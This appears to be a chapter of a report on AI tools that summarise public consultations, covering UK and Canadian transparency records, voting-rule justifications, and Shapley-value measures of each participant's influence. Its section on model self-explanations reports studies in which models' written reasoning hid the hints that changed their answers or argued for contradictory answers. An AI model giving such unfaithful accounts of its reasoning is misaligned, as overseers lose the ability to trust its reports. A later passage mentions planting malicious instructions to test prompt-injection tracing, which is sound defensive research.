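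Geist could make his case, and others can dispute it, only because the experts' papers were public. Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, credits the department for this because critics could start work at once instead of waiting on access to information requests. Geist believed that the government had withheld the public's answers, but the ISED (2026) catalogue entry lists their publication date as 2 February 2026.

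Attard-Frost notes in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that the published dataset has no names but includes people's jobs, employers and personal anecdotes, which might let a reader work out who they are. Respondents also could not opt out of having language models process their answers. ISED could have reduced the risk of identification by releasing redacted answers with the label the models gave each one, and keeping the full text for an auditor. Outsiders could still have counted the themes from the labels.

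### Transparency records in the UK

Under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), public bodies fill in a record for each algorithmic tool. Tier 1 of the record describes the tool in a few sentences for the general public. Tier 2, for journalists, campaigners and other informed readers, covers who is responsible for the tool, how it fits into decisions, how staff review its output, what appeals exist, which models and data it uses, how well it performs, and what risks it carries. Most teams need three to five hours to complete a record. They can leave out details that would compromise security, reveal commercial secrets, or help people game the tool.

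The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires central government departments to publish records for tools in pilot or full use, and specifically includes tools that summarise consultation submissions for officials. But departments have to publish only one record per tool, not one per consultation, and the standard doesn't require them to publish prompts.

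The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) describes Consult, the government's main tool for this work, in a record titled *Consult*. The record sets out each step, from judging whether a response agrees with the proposal to matching it with topics, and reports tests against human reviewers. The tool is a chain of prompts, and the team has released the code, so outsiders can learn much more about how it works than they can about ISED's system. The entry for model version is less useful, because it gives the version of the interface through which the software reaches GPT-4o rather than of the model itself. That version is dated February 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-4o.

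DSIT published the record in May 2025, earlier than the rules required, because Consult was still in development. As of May 2026 the record showed no updates and still described a "pre-deployment" tool with a few test users. Meanwhile officials had used Consult on a live Scottish Government consultation and then on a review of the water industry. Stokel-Walker reports that it sorted more than 50,000 responses to the water review in about two hours.

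Even an up-to-date record would leave out what happened in a particular consultation. The UK government's evaluation of Consult describes a sign-off step in which the policy team can add, edit or remove themes before the tool sorts the responses. If officials on the water review had merged two themes, the record for Consult would be the same. Each consultation report needs a short annex with the code version, the exact model and the list of themes before and after the officials' changes.

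The Department for Transport's CAT does not appear to have a transparency record, though one may exist under another name. The department has piloted CAT on live consultations with 200,000 responses in total, so the policy seems to require a record. The department did publish an evaluation, which covers the method and accuracy in more depth than a transparency record normally would.

The council that consulted on its high street would not have to publish anything under this policy, because the standard is mandatory only for central government and recommended for everyone else. Yet local authorities are starting to use the same kind of software. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a pilot, with funding from the housing ministry, in which AI helps planning teams group and summarise residents' and developers' comments on local plans.

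## Explaining how an outcome was reached

If P5 asks why the council published permanent closure rather than the weekend trial, the council can answer with a trace, a justification or the model's own account. A trace lists the steps: the model predicted five rankings, and closure beat the trial by 3 to 2. A justification is an argument that anyone who accepts certain principles of fair voting has to pick closure from those rankings. For the model's own account, the council asks the language model for its reasons and passes on the reply.

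A trace of the system's steps mainly helps someone who suspects a miscount. *Explainable Voting* (Peters, Procaccia and colleagues, 2020) points out that a trace lets voters check that the system applied the rule correctly, but is unlikely to convince them that the decision was a good one. A justification is meant to do that. According to the survey *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, 2022), most research on explaining votes, rent divisions and similar procedures has focused on justifications. The model's own account of how it reached the outcome is the easiest explanation to produce and the least reliable.

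The council can explain its count completely, but it can explain much less about the two earlier steps, in which models wrote the drafts and predicted the rankings.

### Tracing the count

With three statements there are three head-to-head comparisons:

| Comparison | Result | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 to 2 | P1, P2, P5 | P3, P4 |
| A against C | 3 to 2 | P1, P2, P5 | P3, P4 |
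| B against C | 3 to 2 | P1, P2, P3 | P4, P5 |

The Schulze method picks A because A beats both of the others, and the count involved no other steps. The table would also show P5 where the mistake is, since it wrongly lists P5 among those who prefer A to B and among those who prefer C to B.

A cycle takes slightly more explaining. In the earlier example with 23 voters, X's supporters will want to know why Y won although X beat it head to head. Y won because its chain of victories through Z was stronger than X's direct win. This fully explains how the rule produced the outcome, but a supporter of X may well ask why chains should count.

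### Justifying a result from principles

In social choice theory, an axiom is a principle that a good voting rule should satisfy, such as treating all voters alike. *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving* (Boixel and Endriss, 2020) defines a justification as having two parts. The first is a set of axioms that the audience accepts. The second is a minimal set of applications of those axioms to particular ballots that together leave only one possible outcome. At least one voting rule must satisfy all the axioms, because a contradictory set would "prove" any outcome.

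Three axioms are enough for the five residents:

- Faithfulness: if only one person votes, that person's first choice wins.
- Cancellation: if every head-to-head comparison is a tie, all the options tie.
- Reinforcement: if two separate groups vote and some options win in both, exactly those options win when the groups vote together.

The argument then goes as follows.

1. The model ranked the statements A B C for P1 and C B A for P4. These are exact opposites, so between these two residents every comparison is a tie, and by cancellation all three statements tie.
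2. P3 has B C A and P5 has A C B. These are opposites too, so again all three statements tie.
3. By reinforcement, the three statements also tie when these four residents vote together.
4. That leaves P2, with A B C. By faithfulness, A wins when P2 votes alone.
5. A is the only statement that wins in both groups, so by reinforcement A wins when all five vote.

Peters and colleagues use the same moves in an example with three voters. The argument doesn't mention the Schulze method, and a resident could follow it without knowing any voting theory. It doesn't help P5, though, because a justification takes the rankings as given. P5 and P3 actually both want the weekend trial most, but the model's error made P5's ranking the exact opposite of P3's, and step 2 cancels the two out.

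Arguments like this can get long. Peters and colleagues prove that they can justify any result of the Borda count in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of options, and that arguments using axioms of this kind cannot in general be much shorter. Going from three statements to sixteen could mean about 28 times as many steps. The number of voters matters far less. For the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, with more than 3,000 voters, their explanation was barely longer than one for eight voters.

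Weak axioms also lead to long arguments. *A Calculus for Computing Structured Justifications for Election Outcomes* (Boixel, Endriss and de Haan, 2022) gives the example of a three-member committee choosing between two planets for a song contest. Two members prefer Earth, which most people would accept as reason enough for Earth to win. The derivation from four basic axioms starts by supposing that Earth is not the sole winner, then splits into two cases and reaches a contradiction in each.

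A stronger axiom makes the explanation shorter. The Condorcet principle holds that if a majority prefers one option to each of the others, that option alone should win. Under this principle, the first two rows of the table justify choosing statement A in a single step.

The council should use this shorter justification for another reason. Boixel and Endriss note that no rule can satisfy both the Condorcet principle and reinforcement in its usual form. The council's rule, the Schulze method, satisfies the Condorcet principle, so it must sometimes violate reinforcement. The five-step argument identifies the right winner but relies on reinforcement, so a resident who read it could get a false idea of what the council would have decided with different ballots.

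*Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) calls it counterfactual deception when an explanation is true of the actual outcome but misleads people about how other ballots would have been handled. In one example, a rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses the Borda count. Suppose there is no Condorcet winner, and officials tell a voter who insists on Borda that they used Borda. The winner is the one that voter wanted, but the statement is misleading because the officials would have ignored Borda if there had been a Condorcet winner. The risk grows if a system writes a separate justification for each person, because two participants who compare theirs may find that they can't both be true.

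Boixel and Endriss prove that a single set of axioms can never justify two different outcomes from the same ballots. However, different sets of axioms can justify different outcomes. In the 23-voter example, the axioms behind the Borda count justify Z, while the Schulze method elects Y. An official who chose the axioms after seeing the ballots could defend whichever result they liked, so the council should include the axioms in the file it hashes before the consultation opens.

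All of this assumes that the system actually applies a rule. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, trained neural networks to imitate voting rules and found that highly accurate networks still often broke the rules' axioms. If an operator asks a model to pick the winner "as the Schulze method would", the operator can't rely on the justifications for the Schulze method to defend the result, even if the model usually picks the right winner.

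### Why an option had to lose

People whose option lost usually want to know why. In *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions*, Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2026) look for the smallest set of head-to-head results that guarantees an option's defeat, whatever the remaining results are.

For the weekend trial, it is enough to show that A beat both B and C. The result between B and C makes no difference. A's win over B would not be enough on its own, because if C had beaten A and B had beaten C, the three would have formed a cycle and B might have won.

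The savings are larger with sixteen drafts, which produce 120 comparisons. The Copeland rule elects the option with the most head-to-head wins. If a draft lost to eight others, those eight defeats are enough to explain why it was not elected. It can have at most seven wins, and the average is 7.5, so some other draft must have more. Contet and colleagues show that under this rule, explaining a defeat never takes more comparisons than there are options, whereas explaining a victory can take almost all the comparisons when all options are tied.

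The researchers work out such explanations for six rules, including Borda and Copeland. Similar reasoning can work for the Schulze method, which isn't one of the six. In the example with 23 voters, X had to lose because 15 voters prefer Z to X, while X's best chain back to Z runs through Y and its weakest link is only 12 voters. This is shorter than the full explanation, which uses all three comparisons, but it doesn't explain why Y won, which is what X's supporters asked. The shortest explanation isn't always the most useful, and the researchers say user studies are needed to find out which explanations people prefer.

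When the outcome is a slate of statements, the losers are the people with no statement of their own on it. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) recommends using prices to explain these outcomes. Each voter gets a budget of imaginary money, and budgets can differ between voters. An option's supporters pool their money to buy it. If an option is missing from the slate, it is because its supporters didn't have enough money left to buy it.

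Residents can read this as a kind of receipt. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a committee of 38 residents who judged 121 funding proposals and divided CHF 378,901 among 43 of them, using a rule based on such budgets. The members received tables of the outcome and receipts on the day of the decision.

### What the model's steps leave unexplained

P5 cannot learn from any of these methods why the model put the weekend trial last. The Habermas Machine's predictions come from a model that outputs a score for each statement, without reasons. The council can at least report how close the scores were. Suppose the model predicted that P5 would score wider pavements at 1.0 and the trial at 0.9. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a 52% chance that P5 prefers wider pavements, little better than a coin toss. P5 would learn more from this number than from a fluent paragraph about their priorities.

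The council can also experiment by changing the opinions and running the model again. It could add "I'd be happy with a trial first" to P5's opinion and see whether the trial moves up. If it does, P5's original opinion left out information that affects the model's ranking. The council can test the drafts in the same way. If it removes P4's opinion and wider pavements disappear from every new draft, P4's opinion was probably the source, although the council would need several runs to rule out chance. The council still couldn't explain why the model produced one wording rather than another.

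Another option is to show people the evidence for a prediction. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, built a system in which an AI interviewer talks with each participant for 45 minutes. The language model GPT-4.1 then picks out the passages relevant to a policy proposal and predicts the participant's support for it on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants see where the system has placed them, can read and listen to their own passages, and can click a button to disagree.

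A participant can easily check whether a passage is accurate and fair to show to others. Checking whether the passage affected the score is harder, because GPT-4.1 picked out the passages in one step and made the prediction from the full transcript in another.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 write out its reasoning before giving the score, since this tends to improve accuracy. Such reasoning can improve an answer and still leave out what determined it, so showing it to participants may not explain how the score was reached.

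In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer without learning that the hint had changed it.

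In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models, without giving them hints, whether one thing was larger than another, and separately asked the same question the other way round. Sometimes a model answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of the pairs of questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it on 0.04% when it reasoned at length first.

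The two results are compatible, because a model can give perfectly consistent answers and still omit from its explanation what influenced them. Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The tests are easy to repeat, and the second suits an aggregator well. An operator can ask the model whether P5 would prefer B to C, then whether P5 would prefer C to B, and discard the explanation if the answers contradict each other.

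Until an operator has run such tests on its own system, it should label a model's explanation of itself as text the model wrote, and should not use that explanation when deciding any challenge.

### Which "why this and not that?" questions have answers

| Design | The operator can answer from its records | The operator can only test, or ask the model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated election | Why did this draft beat that one? | Why did the model think I preferred that one? Why did no draft contain my proposal? |
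| Slate | Why did the system match me to this statement and not that one? | Why did the model write no better statement for my group? |
| Theme classifier | Why does this theme have a higher count? | Why is my response under this heading and not that one? |
| Opinion map, as on Polis | Why does this statement count as common ground and that one not? | None, if the operator publishes how the software groups people and picks statements to show them |
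| Fairness rule applied word by word | Why did this word score higher than that one at this point? | Why this whole text and not a different one? |
| Single-prompt summary | None | Why this statement and not any other? |

An answer from the records may still be wrong if it depends on a wrong prediction, as P5's does. But P5 can use the records to find which prediction to dispute. A single-prompt summary has no recorded predictions to dispute, and the operator can best answer P5 by experimenting with the prompt or the responses.

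Outcomes in Polis are easy to explain because participants cast the votes themselves. Explanations of the slate are weaker than they appear because they rely on predicted levels of agreement that a participant may never see.

### Whether explanations make losers accept the result

Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022) ran the main experiment on this question in *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction*. They told each of 465 people in the United States that they were one of 29 voters ranking three brands of cereal. They assigned each participant a ranking and paid a bonus that depended on how high the winner placed in it. The winner was always the participant's second or third choice. One group saw only the ballots and the winner. A second group also saw up to three reasons for the outcome written by other people, and a third saw reasons that software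 had generated from features such as the number of last-place votes.

On scales from 1 to 5, the explanations closed 13% to 22% of the gap between the average score without an explanation and a perfect 5. If that average had been 3, the gain would be about 0.3 to 0.4 of a point. The gain was larger for people whose last choice had won. The software's reasons also significantly reduced the share of people who thought a different brand should have won, while the human-written reasons did not.

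Explanations helped most when the winner did not have the most first-place votes. When first-place votes were the winner's only advantage, explanations did not increase satisfaction and increased acceptance only a little, perhaps because people already understood that kind of victory. The Schulze method can easily choose a winner that doesn't have the most first-place votes, so this result is encouraging for systems that use it.

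In the same experiment, the researchers used two of the sets of ballots twice, each time with a different winner, and explanations raised acceptance at least slightly for both winners. Some of the human-written reasons credited the winner with a strength on which another brand did better. A good argument for a result can therefore make people more content with it whether or not it is the right one. If the council sent P5 the five-step argument for closure, P5 might drop a justified complaint.

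Explanations are better judged by whether they help people notice mistakes. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring this. Its 271 participants saw how five friends had rated ten restaurants and which restaurant a system had recommended. Some saw only this, some also got a sentence explaining the system's rule, and some got the sentence and a bar chart. Participants then had to predict recommendations, work out which changes would alter them, and spot incorrect ones.

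Neither kind of explanation improved participants' scores or their own sense of how well they understood the system, but the rule itself made a difference. The sentence was short, and even the group without it could see every rating, so a better explanation might still help. But an operator who wants participants to be able to check a result may do better by choosing a simple rule than by explaining a complicated one well.

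People also seem to want to know how others fared. The survey by Suryanarayana and colleagues describes a study of Spliddit, a website that helps housemates divide the rent. Participants who saw only their own outcome thought the division unfair, while those who saw everyone's preferences and outcomes thought it fair. The council can't easily show everyone's preferences, because publishing all five rankings could identify P4.

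Fulay and colleagues tested a way for people to learn about one another without using real names. In their experiment, 181 online workers each faced decisions that went against their stated preferences, on questions such as whether to raise the US federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. Some participants explored a map of predicted support, where they could hear other people describe the experiences behind their views. These participants rated the decisions as more legitimate, trusted them more and thought better of the people who disagreed, but they weren't consistently more willing to engage with those people.

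The map explained why other people disagreed, but little about how the system counted votes. It also let participants see their own predicted position and object to it, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from hearing other people's views and how much from being able to correct the prediction.

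## Measuring each participant's influence on the collective statement

After the council has explained why permanent closure won, P3 may still ask whether it was worth writing in. To answer, the council has to work out what it would have published if P3's opinion had been missing or different. P3's influence is the difference between that statement and the one the council did publish. Influence is easy to confuse with whether the statement represents P3's view, whether P3 endorses it, or whether it resembles what P3 wrote.

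### Getting what you want without affecting the result

Suppose a sixth resident, P6, also wrote in favour of permanent closure, but the council's spam filter deleted the message. The published statement represents P6's view well and shares some phrases with the deleted message. P6 agrees with all of it and would vote for it. P6 still had no influence on the statement, because neither the models nor the staff read the message.

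By contrast, the ranking that the council counted under P5's name decided the result, but P5 wanted a different result.

P6 was lucky in the political theorist Brian Barry's sense of the word. According to *power and luck* (2012), Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as how much that probability rises if you try.

Many evaluations of aggregators measure something closer to luck than to influence. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) tests a language model that leads group chats towards agreement, and scores it by the cosine similarity between each user's initial position and the final consensus. Software converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then compares the directions in which the two lists point. P6's message would score highly on this measure even though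 it was deleted.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents write opinions and rank statements on behalf of their users. The researchers asked two language models whether the platform's winning statements represented users better than statements generated from a single prompt. One model preferred the platform's statement in 62% of the comparisons where it gave a consistent answer, and the other in 93%. The difference shows how much such scores depend on the judge, and neither score measures whether a user's own agent affected the winning statement.

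A participant with a grievance will usually care most about representation, but an auditor also needs to know about influence, because a system that ignored every opinion and published an agreeable statement could still score well on representation.

### Who could have changed the vote

The council can easily measure a resident's influence on the count by changing that resident's ranking and counting again. There are six ways to rank three statements, so there are five alternatives to the ranking the model predicted for each resident.

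| Resident | Predicted ranking | Alternatives that change the winner |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | A B C | 4 of 5 |
| P2 | A B C | 4 of 5 |
| P3 | B C A | none |
| P4 | C B A | none |
| P5 | A C B | 3 of 5, and another produces a three-way tie |

P1, P2 and P5 gave A its majority, and any one of them could have removed that majority by ranking A lower. P3 and P4 had already ranked A last, so neither could have reduced its support further.

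Deleting a participant's ranking is a different test of influence from changing it. Without P1's ranking, every comparison is a 2 to 2 tie, so all three statements tie. Without P5's ranking, A and B tie for first place. In both cases the tie-break rule decides the outcome. A council that reports influence has to say whether it deleted rankings or changed them.

All this describes one set of rankings. A voting-power index describes the rule itself, before anyone has voted. Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2019), in *Influence in Weighted Committees*, define one that works for three or more options and for several rules, including the Schulze method. They treat every possible set of rankings as equally likely, change one voter's ranking at random, and find the probability that the winner changes:

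$$I_i = \frac{\Pr(\text{a random change to } i\text{'s ranking changes the winner})}{\Pr(\text{the same, if } i \text{ were a dictator})}$$

A dictator here is someone whose first choice always wins. With three options, four of a dictator's five alternative rankings would change the winner, so the denominator is 4/5. The index runs from 0, for someone whose ranking never matters, to 1. The voters' scores need not add up to 1, since several people, or none, may be able to change the result.

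Each resident has one vote and the Schulze method treats all voters alike, so all five have the same index. P3 and P4 had the same chance as the others of being decisive, but with these rankings they happened to have no influence.

With two options, the index reduces to the much older Penrose-Banzhaf index. A voter in a group of five is decisive when the other four split 2 to 2, which happens with probability 6/16, or 37.5%. With 1,001 voters, the probability is about 2.5%. It is that high only because the calculation assumes that each of the others is independently equally likely to support either side. If each instead has a 60% chance of supporting one particular side, the probability falls to about one in 30 billion.

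The index is more useful when some people cast more votes than others, as would happen if the council let a residents' association submit rankings for its members. Kurz and colleagues describe a hiring committee whose three groups have 6, 5 and 3 votes and each vote as a bloc. Any two groups form a majority, so all three groups have equal power when there are two candidates. With three candidates, the smallest group's index is 0.53 under the Schulze method and 0.36 under the Borda count. The largest group's index is 0.60 under Schulze and 0.68 under Borda.

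When people agree, asking who was decisive gives the odd answer that no one was. All five residents would have accepted the weekend trial, so no single resident could have changed the result of a vote on it. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose a graded measure instead. If $k$ other votes would have to change before yours became decisive, your degree of responsibility for the result is $1/(k+1)$. In a 5 to 0 vote, two other people would have to switch sides first, so each resident gets 1/3. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives 1/501 for each voter in a vote of 1,001 to 0. Telling participants their degree of responsibility is fairer than telling them their vote made no difference.

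The vote only chooses among the drafts, though. P4 had no power over the count, but without P4's opinion there might have been no draft about wider pavements to vote on.

### Removing one opinion and drafting again

The leave-one-out method measures how much the statement changes when it is drafted again without P4's opinion. This can show how much that opinion influenced the text and whether it was the source of an idea. The statement also varies between runs on the same opinions, so the council has to measure that variation and subtract it from the total change.

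1. Run the drafting model many times on all five opinions, and find the average distance between pairs of the resulting statements. Distance can be one minus cosine similarity.
2. Run it many times without P4's opinion, and find the average distance between these statements and the ones from step 1.
3. Subtract the first average from the second.

$$\text{influence}_i = \bar d(\text{with } i, \text{without } i) - \bar d(\text{with } i, \text{with } i)$$

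If the averages are 0.24 and 0.31, P4's influence is the difference, 0.07. A council that didn't subtract would credit P4 with 0.31, most of which is due to chance.

Scoring can add noise of its own. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, study how to pay writers whose documents a language model summarises. They had one model write summaries and rate them, and found that about 53% of the variation between runs came from the writing and 47% from the rating. They averaged four ratings of each summary to reduce the noise from rating. Using embedding distances instead of ratings avoids that noise, since the same text normally gets the same embedding.

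An operator that runs its own model can avoid redrafting the statement. It computes the probability the model assigns to the published text, with P4's opinion in the prompt and without it. P4's score is how far the probability falls when the opinion is removed. Many companies that sell access to models do not reveal these probabilities, so operators that use those models have to compare texts instead.

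The council also has to decide which of P4's inputs to remove. If it deletes P4's opinion from the drafting prompt but keeps P4's predicted ranking, it measures influence on the drafts alone. If it deletes both and runs the whole system again, the change in the final statement reflects P4's influence on both the drafts and the vote. A tiny change in the drafts can then change which one wins, and a large change can leave the final statement unaffected because the altered draft would have lost anyway.

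Leave-one-out has a worse problem, which more runs won't fix. When two people say the same thing, removing either one changes nothing, because the other's opinion is still there. Both score zero, even if the whole statement is based on what they said. In one deliberation on Habermolt, agents wrote 54 opinions without first interviewing their users on the topic, and 36 of those opinions began with the same phrase. Removing any one of those 36 would probably have had almost no effect.

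A simple remedy is to group the participants who made the same point and remove the whole group at once. This measures the group's influence but does not show how to divide it among the members.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, gives one answer. Imagine adding the participants' opinions one at a time in a random order, and noting how much closer each addition brings the model's text to the published statement. A participant's Shapley value is the average of that gain over all possible orders. With $N$ for the set of $n$ participants, and $v(S)$ for the closeness of the text that the model writes from the opinions in $S$ alone,

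$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

Suppose that, of three participants, X and Y say the same thing and Z says something else. A text written from X's opinion, Y's opinion or both scores 0.6 for closeness to the published statement. A text written from Z's opinion alone scores 0.4. A text written from Z's opinion and at least one of the other two scores 1, and a text written from no opinions scores 0.

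Leave-one-out gives X a score of 0, because the text from Y and Z still scores 1. Y also gets 0, because the text from X and Z still scores 1. Without Z, the score falls from 1 to 0.6, so Z gets 0.4. The three participants' scores add up to 0.4, so the other 0.6 isn't credited to anyone.

For the Shapley values, there are six orders to go through:

| Order | X adds | Y adds | Z adds |
|---|---|---|---|
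| X, Y, Z | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| X, Z, Y | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Y, X, Z | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Y, Z, X | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Z, X, Y | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Z, Y, X | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

When two participants make the same point, the Shapley value splits the credit between them. It is the only method that meets four conditions together: the scores add up to the total, participants who always contribute equally get equal scores, a participant who never adds anything gets zero, and scores from separate questions can be added together.

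These guarantees hold for any $v$, so the meaning of the scores depends entirely on what the operator chose $v$ to measure. Ye and Yoganarasimhan had a model rate each summary from 0 to 10 for how much relevant information it covered. Scores based on those ratings show which documents improved the summary. If $v$ instead measures closeness to the published statement, the scores show which opinions account for the statement's content.

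The assumption that a text generated from no opinions scores 0 is also unrealistic. A model given only the question about the high street would probably write something balanced about traders, pedestrians and deliveries. If that text had a closeness of 0.7, the five residents' scores would add up to at most 0.3. The council should publish this baseline with any scores, because it indicates how much of the statement the model could have written before anyone replied.

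P3's score can also be negative, which happens when adding P3's opinion tends to pull the text away from the published statement. Ye and Yoganarasimhan suggest that a platform summarising documents can drop those with negative scores, but a council that did the same would be removing the opinions of people who disagree with its statement.

### Approximating Shapley values

Computing exact Shapley values requires generating a text from every non-empty subset of the opinions, or $2^n - 1$ texts for $n$ opinions. Eight documents require 255 texts, which Ye and Yoganarasimhan generated and rated with GPT-4o for about $1.30. Each additional document roughly doubles the cost.

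The usual shortcut is to sample some of the orders at random. Ye and Yoganarasimhan instead propose Cluster Shapley, which groups documents with similar embeddings, computes exact Shapley values for the groups, and divides each group's value equally among its members. They tested it on 48 questions about Amazon products, each with the eight most relevant customer reviews, and compared it with two rules that need almost no computation. One splits the credit equally, and the other according to how closely each review matches the question.

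| Method | Average error, percent | Average error, points | Cost compared with exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 158% | 0.33 | almost none |
| Split by relevance | 32% | 0.34 | almost none |
| Cluster Shapley, few large groups | 26% | 0.23 | 2% |
| Cluster Shapley, medium groups | 17% | 0.16 | 38% |
| Cluster Shapley, small groups | 12% | 0.09 | 60% |

The average review was worth 1.08 points. Measured in points, the equal split did no worse than the split by relevance, so its huge percentage error must come mainly from reviews worth almost nothing, where a small error in points is a large percentage error. One such review, worth 0.17 points, mostly praised the quick shipping, when the question was about the quality of a games controller.

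Even so, an error of 0.33 is large relative to an average of 1.08. An operator who assures participants that every response counted equally is assuming an equal split, which poorly described what the model did in this test.

The results are less reassuring for a consultation for two reasons. To compare the methods fairly, the researchers wrote only one summary per subset and reused it, so the errors don't include the variation between runs. Customer reviews of one product also differ less sharply than political opinions do. "Close the street to cars" and "never close the street to cars" share most of their words, and an embedding may place them near each other. Cluster Shapley would then group two opponents together and give them the same score, so someone should read the opinions in each group before relying on the groups.

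### Tracing a sentence back to a few opinions

Sometimes the council doesn't need a score for everyone. If the statement contains an odd proposal, it may only want to know which of 1,000 opinions the proposal came from. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, built a tool for tracing a model's output back to a few passages in a very long input. To find the five most important passages, it works like this:

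1. Split the input into a handful of groups.
2. Score each group's contribution to the output, for example with sampled Shapley values.
3. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Cut each remaining group in half and repeat until each group is a single passage.

The researchers tested TracLLM mostly by planting text. In one experiment they inserted the same malicious instruction five times into documents of about 11,000 words and checked whether each method could find it. Of the passages TracLLM picked out, 94% contained part of the planted text, compared with 68% for ordinary sampled Shapley values, 22% for asking the model to cite its own sources, and 17% for leave-one-out. Leave-one-out did badly for the same reason it gave X and Y zero, since four copies of the instruction remained whenever it removed one.

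Of the methods that performed well, the one that needed the least computation gave the model each passage on its own and checked how likely the model was to produce the same output. It also scored 94%, and took about 4 seconds per document, compared with almost 7 minutes for TracLLM. This worked because a single copy of the instruction was enough to produce the output. A consensus statement usually draws on several opinions, and no single opinion would lead the model to write it, so TracLLM should have more of an advantage. These experiments did not test either method on collective statements.

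TracLLM suits an investigation better than a report to participants. It returns a fixed number of passages and no scores for the others, so if it returned five, 995 of 1,000 people would learn only that they were not in the top five. It also averages only the largest fifth or so of each passage's contributions, which makes influential passages easier to spot but means the scores are no longer true Shapley values. The council could use it to look for a prompt injection, or to check whether a detail in the statement came from any resident.

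### The weight of majorities and minorities in the Habermas Machine

In the original Habermas Machine study, Tessler and colleagues measured influence without removing any opinions. They placed each group's opinions and its statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", and worked out how far the statement lay towards each side.

They embedded each text as a list of 768 numbers, and for each question they found the direction that runs from the "disagree" position to the "agree" position. The score of a text is how far it lies along that direction. They then modelled the score of each group statement as a mixture:

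$$\text{statement} = w \cdot \text{minority} + (1 - w) \cdot \text{majority}$$

In the high street case, suppose the three residents in the majority have an average score of 0.9 for closing the street, and the two in the minority have an average of 0.2. A statement that scores 0.62 gives the minority a weight of $w = 0.4$, equal to their share of the group.

In the experiments the minority made up 29% of the group on average, and the first statements gave them a weight of 0.29. After participants wrote critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, so by this measure each person in the minority counted for about 1.4 times as much as each person in the majority. The researchers' explanation is that the first statement appeals to the majority, people in the minority object, and the revision moves towards the minority. This is encouraging, because summaries tend to lose minority views.

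This measures position, though, and is only indirect evidence of influence. The same line would fit P6's deleted message as well as anyone else's. A model that always wrote a text halfway between the two sides would give the minority a weight of 0.5 without reading any participant's views. The first statements clearly don't follow that pattern, but the weight could have risen from 0.29 to 0.36 either because the model responded to the minority's critiques or because its statements generally drifted towards the middle.

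In another experiment, the team generated revised statements with and without the critiques, and 245 participants in 50 groups ranked the versions that used the critiques higher. This works like leave-one-out applied to all the critiques together. It shows that the critiques changed the text in ways people noticed and liked, but it doesn't show which participants' critiques had this effect.

The scores on the line are also rough. They correlated at 0.64 with the positions participants gave in a survey, so they account for about 41% of the variation in those positions. A single line from "disagree" to "agree" also can't represent the view of P4, who wants wider pavements whatever happens to the cars. Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect in their 2026 paper, because common ground often involves new ideas that don't lie between the opinions people started with. Still, 96% of the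 group statements fell within the range of their group's opinions. An operator can easily repeat that check for every consultation and look more closely at any statement that falls outside the range.

### What the methods cost for 1,000 participants

Opinions in the Habermas Machine experiments averaged 65 words. A thousand of them come to 65,000 words, or roughly 87,000 tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a model can read them all once for about 9 cents. The estimates below include only the cost of reading the opinions.

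| Method | Model runs | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recounting the vote with one ranking changed | none | almost nothing |
| Leave-one-out, 20 runs per person | 20,000 | $1,700 |
| Removing one of ten groups, 100 runs per group | 1,100 | $90 |
| Exact Shapley values | about $10^{301}$ | impossible |
| Shapley values from 20 random orders | 20,000 | $870 |
| Cluster Shapley with ten groups | 1,023 | $45 |
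| Equal split, or split by relevance | none | a few cents at most |
| TracLLM, top five opinions, 20 random orders | 1,600 | $20 |
| Embedding analysis | none | a few cents |

The council can often skip the recount, because one person can change the gap between two statements by at most two votes. If the winner leads every other statement by more than two votes, nobody could have changed the result alone.

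The table greatly understates the cost of reliable leave-one-out scores. One opinion in a thousand might move the statement by 0.001, while the distances between ordinary runs have a standard deviation of 0.05. Reducing the error to half that effect would take $(0.05/0.0005)^2$, or 10,000, runs per person, costing about $870,000 for all participants. Sampled Shapley values have the same problem. In a consultation of this size, individual scores from 20 runs would be mostly noise, so the council would do better to measure the influence of groups.

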